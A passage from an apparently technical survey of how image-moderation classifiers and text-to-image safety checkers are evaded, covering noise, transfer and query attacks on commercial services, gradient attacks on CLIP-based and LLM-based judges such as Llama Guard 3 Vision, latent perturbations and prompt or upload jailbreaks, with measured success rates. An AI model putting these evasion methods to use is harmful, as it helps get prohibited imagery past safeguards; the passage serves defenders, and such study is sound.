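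Chew and colleagues tried a lighter method, using a detector to draw red boxes around objects before giving the picture to CLIP. This raised one model's accuracy on off-centre objects from 33.5% to 73.5%. It did not help OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion's checker, whose accuracy stayed at 76.7% on off-centre objects and fell from 94.2% to 87.6% on central ones.

Another approach runs the encoder only once but keeps all the patch vectors. Kang and colleagues compare every patch with every word of a description and train a small network to interpret the table of similarities. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of where objects are in relation to each other, where chance is 25%. They didn't test it on prohibited content. They also found that the word for an object often has a low similarity to the patches that show it, so a developer couldn't skip the training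 and just take the highest patch score.

A checker that works on regions can also blur part of an image instead of blocking all of it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) maps how strongly each part of a generated image contributes to its unsafe meaning, turns the map into a mask and blurs only the masked parts. A false alarm then blurs a patch instead of blocking the whole image, so a higher false-alarm rate is tolerable. But the system has to outline the prohibited content accurately as well as detect it, because a mask that is too small leaves some of that content visible.

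Region checks can't replace the check of the whole picture, because a racist comparison is lost when its parts are cropped separately. Rando and colleagues also suggest training CLIP further so that it gives explicit content more weight. This would avoid cropping, but it would need labelled examples of small prohibited regions in busy scenes.

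## Attacks on commercial image moderation services before generative AI

Before image generators became popular, companies used classifiers to check the pictures that people uploaded to social networks and forums. Many companies sent each upload to a commercial service, such as Google's SafeSearch, Microsoft's moderation API or Baidu's, and used the result to decide whether to publish the picture.

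Outsiders could see only what these services returned, not the models behind them. According to *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019), Google returned a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", Alibaba a score and Baidu a probability. Keeping the models secret gave limited protection, because anyone could open an account with the vendor a site used, test a picture there and post it to the site once it passed. Queries cost between $0.17 and $1.50 per thousand, and Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on free allowances.

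### Ordinary distortions

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, showed that an attacker could fool Google's image-labelling service without knowing anything about the model. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and set randomly chosen pixel values to their minimum or maximum, adding more of this noise until Google's labels were completely different. On average, this took changing 14.25% of the values. One noisy teapot was labelled "biology", though a person could still recognize it as a teapot. Hiding faces from the service took more noise, an average of 23.8% over 40 portraits.

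The researchers concluded that people could get prohibited pictures past a filter in the same way, but they didn't test this. Li and colleagues tested it on five services, using 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians. Baidu and Alibaba sold detectors for politicians because people use such pictures for political insults. The last column of the table covers only the pornographic pictures that the service had caught before the researchers added a common kind of random noise.

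| Service | Pornography caught | Violence caught | Politicians caught | Caught pornography that passed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95% | 32% | 45% | 2% |
| Google | 90% | 30% | not offered | 54% |
| Amazon | 84% | not offered | 57% | 46% |
| Alibaba | 67% | 67% | 49% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 54% | not offered | not offered | 56% |

The paper reports that simple image processing got past the services about 100% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because for two of the five distortions the researchers kept raising the strength until the picture passed, and a picture distorted beyond recognition would pass any filter. The table is a better guide, showing large differences between services and that most violent pictures got past Google and Baidu unaltered.

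Baidu's own security laboratory published a similar study of other companies' services, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019). The researchers distorted 100 pictures of cats and sent them to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller image recognition company. With suitable settings, the distortions made Google, Microsoft and Clarifai mislabel almost every picture, while Amazon still labelled about half correctly. The researchers guessed that Amazon cleaned up pictures before classifying them. The test was easy for the attacker, because any top label other than "cat" counted as a success and Microsoft had recognised only 58 of the 100 cats before any distortion.

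### Perturbations that transfer between models

Random noise has to be fairly strong to evade moderation, so people can see it. Computing a much fainter change requires the model's weights. The services kept these secret, so researchers computed the change on a substitute model, called a surrogate.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested altered images on Clarifai without knowing what data or type of model the company used. Of 100 images altered to fool a single public model, 57% also made Clarifai return irrelevant labels, compared with 76% of 100 images altered to fool several public models at once. A change that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they all share, which would explain the higher rate. Making Clarifai return a specific wrong label was much harder. Only 18% of the second group got a label close to the intended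 one.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), however, found that transfer attacks on services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google performed poorly on average, although some combinations of surrogate, training data and method worked consistently. It tested 180 combinations, using 36,000 altered pictures for each of two tasks. No type of surrogate was best overall, so attackers had no default choice.

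Both studies used general recognition tasks, such as naming objects, so they don't show how well transfer worked against moderation. Li and colleagues thought that it worked less well on moderation services, which combine several components. Goodman and Wei pointed to a shortage of open models for detecting pornography and violence that could serve as surrogates. That obstacle is now much smaller because Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet are all public. So transfer is probably a bigger worry for a service that builds its checker on public parts than it was for Google in 2019.

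### Learning from repeated queries

An attacker can also query the service directly, without a surrogate, using slightly different versions of a picture. With enough answers, the attacker can estimate where the classifier's decision boundary lies.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used queries to make Google Cloud Vision return a label of their choice, which they describe as the first such attack on a commercial system. Their attack worked even though Google's service showed scores for only some of its labels. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ignored Clarifai's scores and used only the name of the brand or celebrity that the service recognised. Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the usual research models, and the paper shows only five examples for each Clarifai model.

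At first, such attacks needed many queries. Li and colleagues put the average for the decision-based method at 1.2 million for a high-resolution image, which would cost $1,800 at Google's price. Their own methods, which concentrated on the most important part of the image, never needed more than 3,000. For pornographic images on Google's service, the median was 660 queries, or about a dollar.

A method that relied on numerical scores got 54% of the pornographic pictures past Microsoft's service, 34% past Baidu's and 19% past Alibaba's. It couldn't run on Google's service, which returned phrases instead of numbers. Another method got 78% past Google's service but damaged the pictures more visibly, so hiding the exact score weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

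*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), which included a commercial nudity detector in its tests, argues that attacks should be measured by how many queries the service flags rather than by the total number of queries. A platform may well close an account that submits a hundred explicit pictures, but it has no reason to notice a hundred harmless ones. The paper therefore limited each attack to 1,000 flagged queries per picture, which is still a lot of explicit pictures to send from one account.

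### Evasion in the wild

All of these attacks took place in experiments. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for real attacks. They collected about 4.04 million images posted in 2018 on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, and searched them for pornographic advertisements altered to avoid detection.

These advertisements need to show a contact, such as a web address or a QR code, and enough explicit content to attract interest. Their search tool therefore kept pictures with text or codes, found the people in them and checked each person separately. On a test set of 500 images, half of them altered advertisements, the tool had 91% precision and 85% recall.

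It found 4,353 altered advertisements, or about one in every 930 images. Four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo, each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of them. These rates understate the detectors' performance, because the researchers counted an advertisement only if at least one of the four had missed it. The detectors also tended to miss the same advertisements. If they had failed independently, about 19% of the advertisements would have got past all four, but 35.6% did, so adding a second or third detector would have helped less than their separate scores suggest.

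The advertisers' methods were crude. Nearly half of the pictures had added noise, about a third had something covering part of the body, and rotation and blurring were also common. The researchers looked for the faint, computed perturbations that most academic papers study and found none. To check that their tool wasn't missing them, they made 200 pictures with such perturbations, and the tool detected 196.

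An advertiser doesn't care whether the picture looks edited, so they have little reason to hide the edit. The closest thing to a counterexample is a profile photo with tiny white dots across the face, which Business Standard reported on in June 2019. Engineers suspected that someone had placed the dots to trick a content filter, but they weren't certain.

The Chinese results may not apply everywhere. A smaller search on Twitter found only six altered advertisements among 80,000 images, and Yuan and colleagues think strict censorship in China gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. But people have also tried to evade moderation on American platforms. According to Wired's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020), some Instagram users in early 2019 got nudity past Facebook's filters by laying patterns over it. Meta has seen people mention breast cancer in posts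 to confuse its systems, so it can't just train them to ignore every post with those words. Wired's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* describes QAnon followers making memes to defeat the tool that reads text in pictures.

### How the companies responded

Facebook retrained its system on the patterned pictures, which stopped that trick but did not fix the underlying weakness. Users then switched to other shapes, as The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn* recounts, and the company set up a team to look for such weaknesses before outsiders found them.

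Li and colleagues reported their attacks to all five vendors and received "very active and positive acknowledgements", though they don't describe any fixes. Hosseini and colleagues had found that filtering out noise before classifying a picture restored most of Google's original labels. Li and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who could respond by adding more noise, and the results were much less consistent. For pornography with one kind of noise, a suitable filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% on Amazon and 7% on Alibaba, but on the other three services the success rate stayed at 90% or more. With a different kind of noise, the same filter raised the share of pornography that got past Alibaba from 3% to 42%.

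Platforms can act against accounts as well as pictures. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered advertisements, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Bans are an imperfect remedy because many of the accounts belonged to ordinary users whom the advertisers had hacked. The advertisers also reused images heavily. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were versions of a single image, so a platform that recognised altered copies of it could have removed nearly all of the campaign's pictures.

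The services kept changing. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that Google's service had become more robust over the previous few years, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. Vendors didn't always tell customers when they changed their services, according to *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020). An attack's success rate from 2017 or 2019 is therefore poor evidence about the same service today.

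### Retests since 2025

The best recent evidence comes from *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), which sent about 600,000 queries to Google SafeSearch, Amazon Rekognition and OpenAI's omni-moderation, a free service built on GPT-4o. Of 1,000 original pornographic pictures, Google's service caught 98.5%, Amazon's 96.2% and OpenAI's 91.2%. The study then applied seven simple distortions to the pictures that each service had caught.

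Some old tricks now hardly work. Removing the colour got 1.1% of the pictures past Google and 1.8% past Amazon, compared with 4% and 11% in Li and colleagues' test. The two studies used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the services have improved. Another simple colour change still got 44% past Amazon, but only 6% past Google and 8% past OpenAI. Random noise got 30% to 46% past each service, even when the pictures had to score above 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. That scale only approximates whether a person could still tell what the pictures showed.

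Amazon's service did best in the 2019 test with cats and worst on that colour change in 2026, so a service's robustness in one test may not last or extend to other content. The stability of OpenAI's service also varied by category. On UnsafeBench pictures, distortions changed its answer most often for self-harm and least often for violence.

Alecci and colleagues excluded pictures that a service had passed before any distortion. This is the right way to measure robustness, but it doesn't show how often services miss unsafe pictures that haven't been altered. OpenAI's service flagged 704 of the 3,010 UnsafeBench pictures in the sexual, violent and self-harm categories. About 1,270 of them are unsafe by the benchmark's own labels, so the service caught at most about 55% of the unsafe ones. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between OpenAI's policy and the benchmark's, but much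 of this content would still pass without any distortion.

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,571 AI-generated optical illusions that hide a hateful word or symbol. Commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, caught less than 2% of them. But they also missed most pictures that showed the same words and symbols openly, and OpenAI documents its hate category as covering only text. The same caution therefore applies, because the result has as much to do with missing categories as with the illusions. A newer method designed to find such hidden content, from *Now You See the Hate* (2026), detected 99.4% of the hidden hate speech and 96.4% of the hidden symbols in a held-out part of the same collection.

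Alecci and colleagues didn't test Microsoft's, Baidu's or Alibaba's services. They advise companies to use image moderation services as one layer among several, and to send uncertain pictures to further checks or human reviewers.

### Uploads and generated pictures

These results apply directly to generated pictures posted on a social network and to photographs uploaded to a generator for editing. They apply much less directly to a hosted generator's output checker, because the user can't edit a picture before the check and never receives a rejected picture to alter and resubmit.

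## How small changes to pixels alter a checker's answer

An attacker who has a checker's weights can calculate how slightly changing any pixel would affect the checker's score, and therefore which combination of small changes would lower the score most.

### Searching within a budget

Researchers treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, f the checker, and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the checker's answer is. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

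maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For a prohibited picture, the loss grows as the checker's score moves towards "safe". The budget ε is meant to keep the picture's content the same. Without it, the attacker could replace the picture with a harmless one, such as a photograph of a teapot. But the budget is only a rough guide to what people notice. Moving a striped shirt one pixel to the left changes many pixel values by far more than most budgets allow, and nobody would see the difference.

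### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a checker that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1, that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, and that the attacker may change each value by 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, by a total of

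150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. When all the weights are the same size, the typical change is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004

The calculated perturbation is therefore nearly 400 times as effective as random noise of the same strength. If the checker turns its score into a probability with the function σ, it assigns a picture with a score of 1 a 73% probability of being unsafe. The calculated perturbation lowers this to 38%, while random noise leaves it at 73%.

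*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like this linear model. It introduced a fast attack that treats the network as linear around the picture and moves every value by the full budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value, and only the signs matter here.

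Real networks are more complicated than this example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response bends as the input changes, and found more bends in the direction of this attack than in random directions. It concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. The example still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the network's response, but on a real network the best direction changes as the image does. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

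### What UnsafeBench measured

Qu and colleagues tested seven of the eight classifiers in UnsafeBench with a budget of 0.01. For each classifier, they drew 500 images it had classified correctly and repeated the draw three times. They left out GPT-4V because its gradients aren't available, so the results don't show whether it is robust.

Random noise had almost no effect on accuracy. The five specialised classifiers kept a robust accuracy of at least 0.999, InstructBLIP at least 0.995 and LLaVA about 0.95. The random noise that got pornography past commercial services was much stronger. The table gives the robust accuracy under three calculated attacks: the one-step attack described above; PGD, which takes repeated steps within the budget; and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest way across the decision boundary.

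| Classifier | One step, web | One step, generated | PGD, web | PGD, generated | DeepFool, web | DeepFool, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.603 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| LAION's detector | 0.603 | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.423 | 0.325 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.707 | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.157 |
| Q16 | 0.497 | 0.313 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
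| NudeNet | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.621 | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.565 | 0.163 | 0.324 |
| LLaVA | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.712 | 0.587 | 0.458 | 0.469 |

The PGD attack reduced every specialised classifier's score to about zero. Under the same attack, LLaVA scored 0.712 on web images and 0.587 on generated ones, but the DeepFool attack lowered both scores to below 0.5.

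Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are more robust than NudeNet, a model trained from scratch. They base this on an average over all four kinds of perturbation, including random noise. On web images, that average is 0.413 for Stable Diffusion's checker and 0.299 for NudeNet. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and under PGD the CLIP-based checkers did no better than NudeNet.

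LLaVA receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder, as do four of the five classifiers that fell to zero, so its advantage may come from the language model on top. That model may make LLaVA more robust, or just harder to attack. An attack on a specialised classifier only has to lower one score. With LLaVA, the researchers had to steer a written answer towards the opposite verdict, because pushing it away from its original answer could produce text unrelated to safety. They gave both kinds of classifier the same maximum number of steps, which may not have been enough for the harder task.

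The results also combine misses with false alarms, because the attack was tested on safe images as well as prohibited ones. This doesn't matter where robust accuracy is zero, since the checker must have missed every prohibited image in the sample. For LLaVA, the share of prohibited images that got through could be higher or lower than the overall error rate.

Qu and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA they had trained on their own labelled images. Under PGD it scored 0.926 on UnsafeBench's test images and 0.886 on another set of generated images, a large improvement even though the training wasn't designed to resist perturbations. The training may have moved most images further from the decision boundary. But training can also flatten the gradients that these attacks follow, in which case a different attack might still succeed.

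### Larger budgets and partial knowledge

The attackers in UnsafeBench knew everything about the classifier. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a detector against an attacker who knows only part of the system, in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. The detector compares each picture's CLIP embedding with those of 1,500 labelled pictures and gives the new picture the label of the most similar one. The labels are safe, pornographic and a middle category for doubtful cases. The attacker has the public encoder but doesn't know which labelled pictures the detector uses.

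That was enough to cut the share of pornographic pictures that the detector labelled correctly from 91.6% to 4.2%, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, about three times UnsafeBench's limit. The detector labelled 89.0% of the pictures safe. A version of CLIP retrained on perturbed pictures still labelled 75.0% correctly. If attackers can edit the pictures, a company that builds a checker on a public encoder therefore gains little by hiding the list of concepts or examples that the checker compares pictures with.

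Pixel changes within this budget can also fool judges built on language models. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's own test of a model that checks conversations containing images. The testers attacked 100 harmful conversations with full access to the model's weights. When the model judged the user's prompt, which included the image, the share of harmful cases it passed as safe rose from 21% to 70%. If the 21 cases it missed before the attack were also missed afterwards, it still caught only 30 of the 79 it had originally caught, or 38%.

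When the model judged the chatbot's written reply instead, altering the image in the prompt helped the attacker much less. The share passed as safe rose from 6% to 22%, and only to 27% with no limit on the changes. Chi and colleagues think this is because the model relied mainly on the reply, which the attacker hadn't touched. They recommend checking both prompts and replies, and restricting image input in safety-critical applications. The pictures came from users rather than a generator, so the test is closer to an upload check than to an output check.

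### Why generated images were easier to perturb

Six of the seven classifiers in UnsafeBench had a lower average robust accuracy on generated images than on web images, with InstructBLIP the exception. The difference is clearest in the one-step results, where Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.603 on web images and 0.353 on generated ones. PGD reduced the specialised classifiers' robust accuracy to zero on both kinds of image, so its results show no gap for them.

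Qu and colleagues looked at the confidence scores of four specialised classifiers and found that they tended to be lower on generated images. An image with a low confidence score is close to the decision boundary, so a smaller change can push it across. In the linear example, an image whose score is a distance m from the threshold crosses it once the budget reaches

ε = m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

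The absolute values of the weights there add up to about 150. An image that scores 1.5 above the threshold therefore needs a budget of 0.01, and one that scores 0.6 above it needs 0.004.

Confidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because LAION's detector had similar median confidence on the two groups but was still easier to fool on generated images. For the same budget, the one-step attack also generally raised the loss more on generated images. The classifiers' scores therefore seem to change more steeply around these images, as well as starting closer to the boundary.

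The researchers attribute both effects to the difference between generated images and the real ones that most of the classifiers were trained on. That doesn't fit MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images and detected sexual content better in them, yet its score fell from 0.707 to 0.474 under the one-step attack. LLaVA shows the same pattern. Other properties of the generated images may matter, such as their greater noise and complexity. Most of them also came from a single generator, Stable Diffusion. Repeating the test with images from a 2026 model would be useful, because they may be much closer to photographs.

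### Who can change pixels before the check

To use one of these attacks, someone needs the checker's gradients, a good substitute for the checker, or many queries to it. They must also be able to change the picture before the checker receives it. A service's checker can therefore have a robust accuracy of zero and still catch some prohibited pictures.

| Situation | Can the user edit pixels before the check? | Can the user calculate gradients? |
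|---|---|---|
| Open-weight generator on the user's own computer | Yes | Yes, if the checker is public |
| Photograph uploaded to a hosted generator | Yes, before the upload check | Only if the service uses a public checker |
| Generated picture posted on a social network | Yes | Only if the network uses a public checker |
| Picture that a hosted generator makes from text | No | Only if the service uses a public checker |

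Users who run the checker on their own computers have everything the attack requires, but they have no reason to carry it out because they can switch the checker off. The same would be true of an app that ran its only check on the user's phone.

Uploads are a more realistic case because the user controls every pixel of the photograph that the service checks. A hosted generator then makes a new picture from that photograph. The user cannot directly control the pixels that reach the output checker, although a perturbed upload can influence them through the generator.

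The research fits reposting best. But most networks don't publish their classifiers, so the attacker must either use a substitute model, with the uneven results described earlier, or query the classifier itself. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* found that at least half of the queries in standard attacks get flagged. It also found that a commercial nudity detector was much harder to evade than the research models, and that the changes needed were typically large enough for people to notice.

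Saving an altered image can also undo the attack, because an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) found that this rounding erased their smallest perturbations, but slightly larger ones survived.

Carlini and Farid doubt that real attackers would limit themselves to invisible changes. Ordinary resizing, cropping or recompression often reduced detection by more than ten percentage points. Someone who needs a fake portrait for a social media profile can also try different portraits until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average if the detector catches 90% of fakes. Their doubt is consistent with the search for altered advertisements on Chinese platforms, which found many crude edits and no calculated perturbations.

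A user of a hosted text-to-image generator can't edit the picture before it is checked, even if they know everything about the checker. UnsafeBench's figures for Stable Diffusion's checker are therefore a poor guide to how often such a service would miss a prohibited picture, but they are a good reason not to reuse that checker to screen uploads.

### Changing the latent instead of the pixels

Someone who runs the generator can also change the latent, the compressed grid of numbers that the decoder turns into pixels. If a change δ is added to the latent z, the checker's answer becomes f(D(z + δ)), where D is the decoder and f is the checker, so the decoder determines which pixel changes are possible.

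For a 512 by 512 pixel image, early versions of Stable Diffusion used a latent of 16,384 numbers, while a CLIP-based checker works from 150,528 pixel values. The decoder is roughly linear for small changes, so changing the latent can move those pixel values in at most 16,384 independent directions, 11% of the number available when changing the pixels directly. An attacker who can change only the latent therefore can't freely raise one pixel while lowering its neighbour.

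This is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Suppose that the available directions in the linear example have no particular relation to the checker's weights. A perturbation with the same overall size, measured by the sum of the squared changes, then keeps about √0.11, or a third, of its effect. It moves the score by 0.5 instead of 1.5, which is still more than 100 times as much as random noise. (Some individual pixels would change by more than 0.01.)

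A real decoder is trained to produce plausible pictures, so changing the latent tends to alter edges, textures and shapes instead of adding speckle. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses this to attack general image classifiers. It changes a picture's latent in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so the decoder's structure limits how the picture can change. The changed picture can look natural even when many pixels differ a lot from the original, so a pixel budget is a poor measure of this kind of attack. Changing the latent can also more easily alter what the picture shows. If the prohibited content disappears, the attack has failed even though the checker passes the picture.

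Carlini and Farid tested two kinds of change on a detector of AI-generated images. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real picture. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changing pixel values by at most one level out of 255 reduced the AUC from about 0.97 to 0.0005, so the detector almost always rated the fake as more likely to be real than the real picture. Changing the generator's internal representation reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17.

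The comparison that makes the pixel attack look stronger is unfair, because that attack used a separate change for each picture while the latent attack used one change for all of them. A latent change tailored to each picture would probably have done more damage. The generator was also StyleGAN, an older design that works differently from a diffusion model.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) changed the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The change passes through the whole denoising process and the decoder before it reaches the detector. The resulting images fooled a detector of AI-generated images while keeping their quality, whereas pixel attacks often added disruptive noise.

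None of these three works tested a checker for prohibited content, which may be harder to fool. Detectors of AI-generated images look for faint traces of the generator, and Carlini and Farid found that they could be fooled with perturbations about a tenth as large as those needed to fool ordinary image classifiers. An attacker evading such a detector can also change the face in a fake portrait freely, since the portrait will still be fake, while an attacker evading a content checker has to keep the prohibited content in the image.

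Users of hosted services usually can't make such changes. *SC-Pro* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompts written to evade checkers, points out that users can't control how a real service samples its latents. Some services let users choose a seed, but this only selects one of many random starting points and doesn't let users enter calculated values.

Random sampling can help the operator, because a prompt that got an image past the checker with one latent may fail with the next. In UnsafeBench, small random changes to pixels almost never altered a checker's answer, but small changes to a latent alter the picture while mostly keeping its meaning. SC-Pro uses these latent changes to look for evasion, by testing whether the checker would have caught slightly different versions of a picture that passed.

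## When the generator is steered towards images the checker passes

A user who can't edit a hosted generator's pictures before the check still controls the prompt and, on some services, can upload a picture as input. An attacker can search for inputs that make the generator produce prohibited pictures that the checker misses.

### The pictures a checker gets wrong

Imagine a person applying the service's policy to every possible picture x. Let h(x) be 1 if the person would call the picture prohibited and 0 if not. Let c(x) be 1 if the checker passes it and 0 if the checker blocks it. The misses form the set

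M = {x : h(x) = 1 and c(x) = 1}

The checker's result also differs from the person's judgment in false alarms, where both values are 0, but false alarms don't help someone who wants a prohibited picture.

Because generation starts from random noise, z, one input p can lead to many different pictures, G(p, z). Setting the prompt filter aside, the attack succeeds whenever the picture falls in M. The probability of that is

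P(G(p, z) ∈ M) = P(h = 1) × P(c = 1 | h = 1)

The first factor is how often the input produces prohibited content, and the second is how often the checker passes that content.

Every real checker misses some images, such as content outside its categories, painted nudes and small figures in busy scenes (which prompt dilution exploits). A checker with 95% recall on a benchmark can still be attacked successfully, because that figure is an average over a fixed collection of pictures. Someone who finds an input that mostly produces pictures the checker misses can keep using it, and the miss rate on that person's pictures may be far above 5%.

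The two factors pull against each other, because the more plainly a picture shows the content, the more likely the checker is to block it. The numbers in this table are invented:

| How plainly the picture shows the content | A person calls it prohibited | The checker passes it if prohibited | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Partly | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Plainly | 95% | 5% | about 5% |

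Here the attacker does best with borderline pictures, which are also the ones people disagree about. In *RISE*, a study of attacks on commercial image services, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) labelled about 1,300 generated pictures themselves. Their agreement was moderate on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57, but only 0.24 on hateful pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The edge of M and any measured success rate therefore depend on who is judging.

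### Trying again

If a checker misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

After 45 attempts, the chance that at least one unsafe image passes is 90%. Reducing the miss rate to 0.5% cuts the chance after 20 attempts from 64% to about 10%, but it reaches 64% again after 205 attempts. A better checker forces the attacker to make more attempts, and how much this matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

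Repeated attempts may not be independent. If the 5% arose because one prompt in 20 always passed and the rest never did, repeating a prompt would not change its result, but there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 different prompts would pass.

*SneakyPrompt*, which searches for prompts automatically, reached a 100% success rate against Stable Diffusion's own checker after an average of 9.5 queries. When the researchers reused the successful prompts with fresh noise, only about 69% passed, because the same prompts now produced different images. For the same reason, a prompt that the checker has just stopped may succeed on the next attempt.

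With filters that read only the prompt, by contrast, a prompt that passed once passed every time, because the text was the same. On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose filter was secret, *SneakyPrompt* had a 57% success rate, and the successful prompts worked on every reuse. This behavior looks more like that of a text filter than an output checker, so the result may be weak evidence of how well OpenAI was checking images at the time.

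### Later attacks

MMA-Diffusion, an attack from 2024, uses both text and images. According to *Mirage*, its image part could get past an output checker only with access to the checker's internal scores and thresholds. *JailbreakDiffBench* tested the text part alone on seven generators behind a prompt filter and an output checker, and no more than 5.25% of attempts succeeded on any generator.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* that benign content elsewhere in a picture can draw a detector's attention away from the prohibited part. They also report success against DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues had no success against that model with an earlier version of the attack, but they only ran a set of prompts and didn't repeat the full search.

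*Mirage* (October 2026) describes an attack that slightly alters the uploaded image and leaves the prompt unchanged. All the attacker knows about the checker is whether each picture passed. The paper is especially useful to defenders because it tests the same attack on three quite different checkers.

### Comparing three checkers

The three checkers are Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based checker, NudeNet's detector and a public classifier from Falconsai. The Falconsai classifier is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture in patches. CLIP's encoder does the same, but Falconsai's developers trained their classifier to label pictures as safe or unsafe. The attacker's target was either a reference picture or a written description. The table gives bypass rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without feedback from queries to the checker.

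| Checker | Image targets, no feedback | Image targets, feedback | Text targets, no feedback | Text targets, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP checker | 7.5% | 80% | 63% | 100% |
| NudeNet | 1.5% | 43.5% | 39% | 96% |
| Vision transformer | 0.5% | 18.5% | 40% | 90% |

Text targets passed far more often, but many of them may not have described anything these checkers are meant to stop. They came from I2P, a widely used collection of "inappropriate" prompts. Jin and colleagues had people relabel its 4,703 prompts and found that 36.3% were harmless or irrelevant to image safety, and only 2.6% were sexual. The CLIP checker and NudeNet check only for sexual content, so they would probably pass many pictures made from these prompts without any attack. *Mirage* used a selection from I2P that may have been more explicit than the full collection, but the image targets are still the better test.

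Another weakness of *Mirage* is that no human checked whether the pictures it counted as successes showed anything prohibited. A picture counted if it passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target exceeded a threshold. With image targets, the threshold excluded almost none of the pictures that passed. Against the CLIP checker, the bypass rate was 80% and the attack success rate was 79.5%.

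The CLIP checker did worst with image targets, probably in part because the attack uses public CLIP encoders, which represent pictures much as that checker does. A checker that has less in common with the generator and with public encoders should be harder to evade. The vision transformer's results fit this, since its bypass rate was still only 28% on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger generator. NudeNet's bypass rate rose from 43.5% to 98% with the change to that generator. A checker that looks fairly strong behind one generator can be nearly useless behind another, so an operator who changes generators needs to test the checker again.

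A checker can also get a low bypass rate by blocking too many harmless images, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms. There is some reason to think the Falconsai classifier does this. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an older attack that learns to produce images its judge labels unsafe, using a Falconsai classifier as the judge. Every attempt succeeded according to the classifier, but none did according to a judge they had calibrated against human labels. The classifier therefore reliably flags some harmless images, although this doesn't show how common such images are in ordinary use.

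### How much feedback is worth

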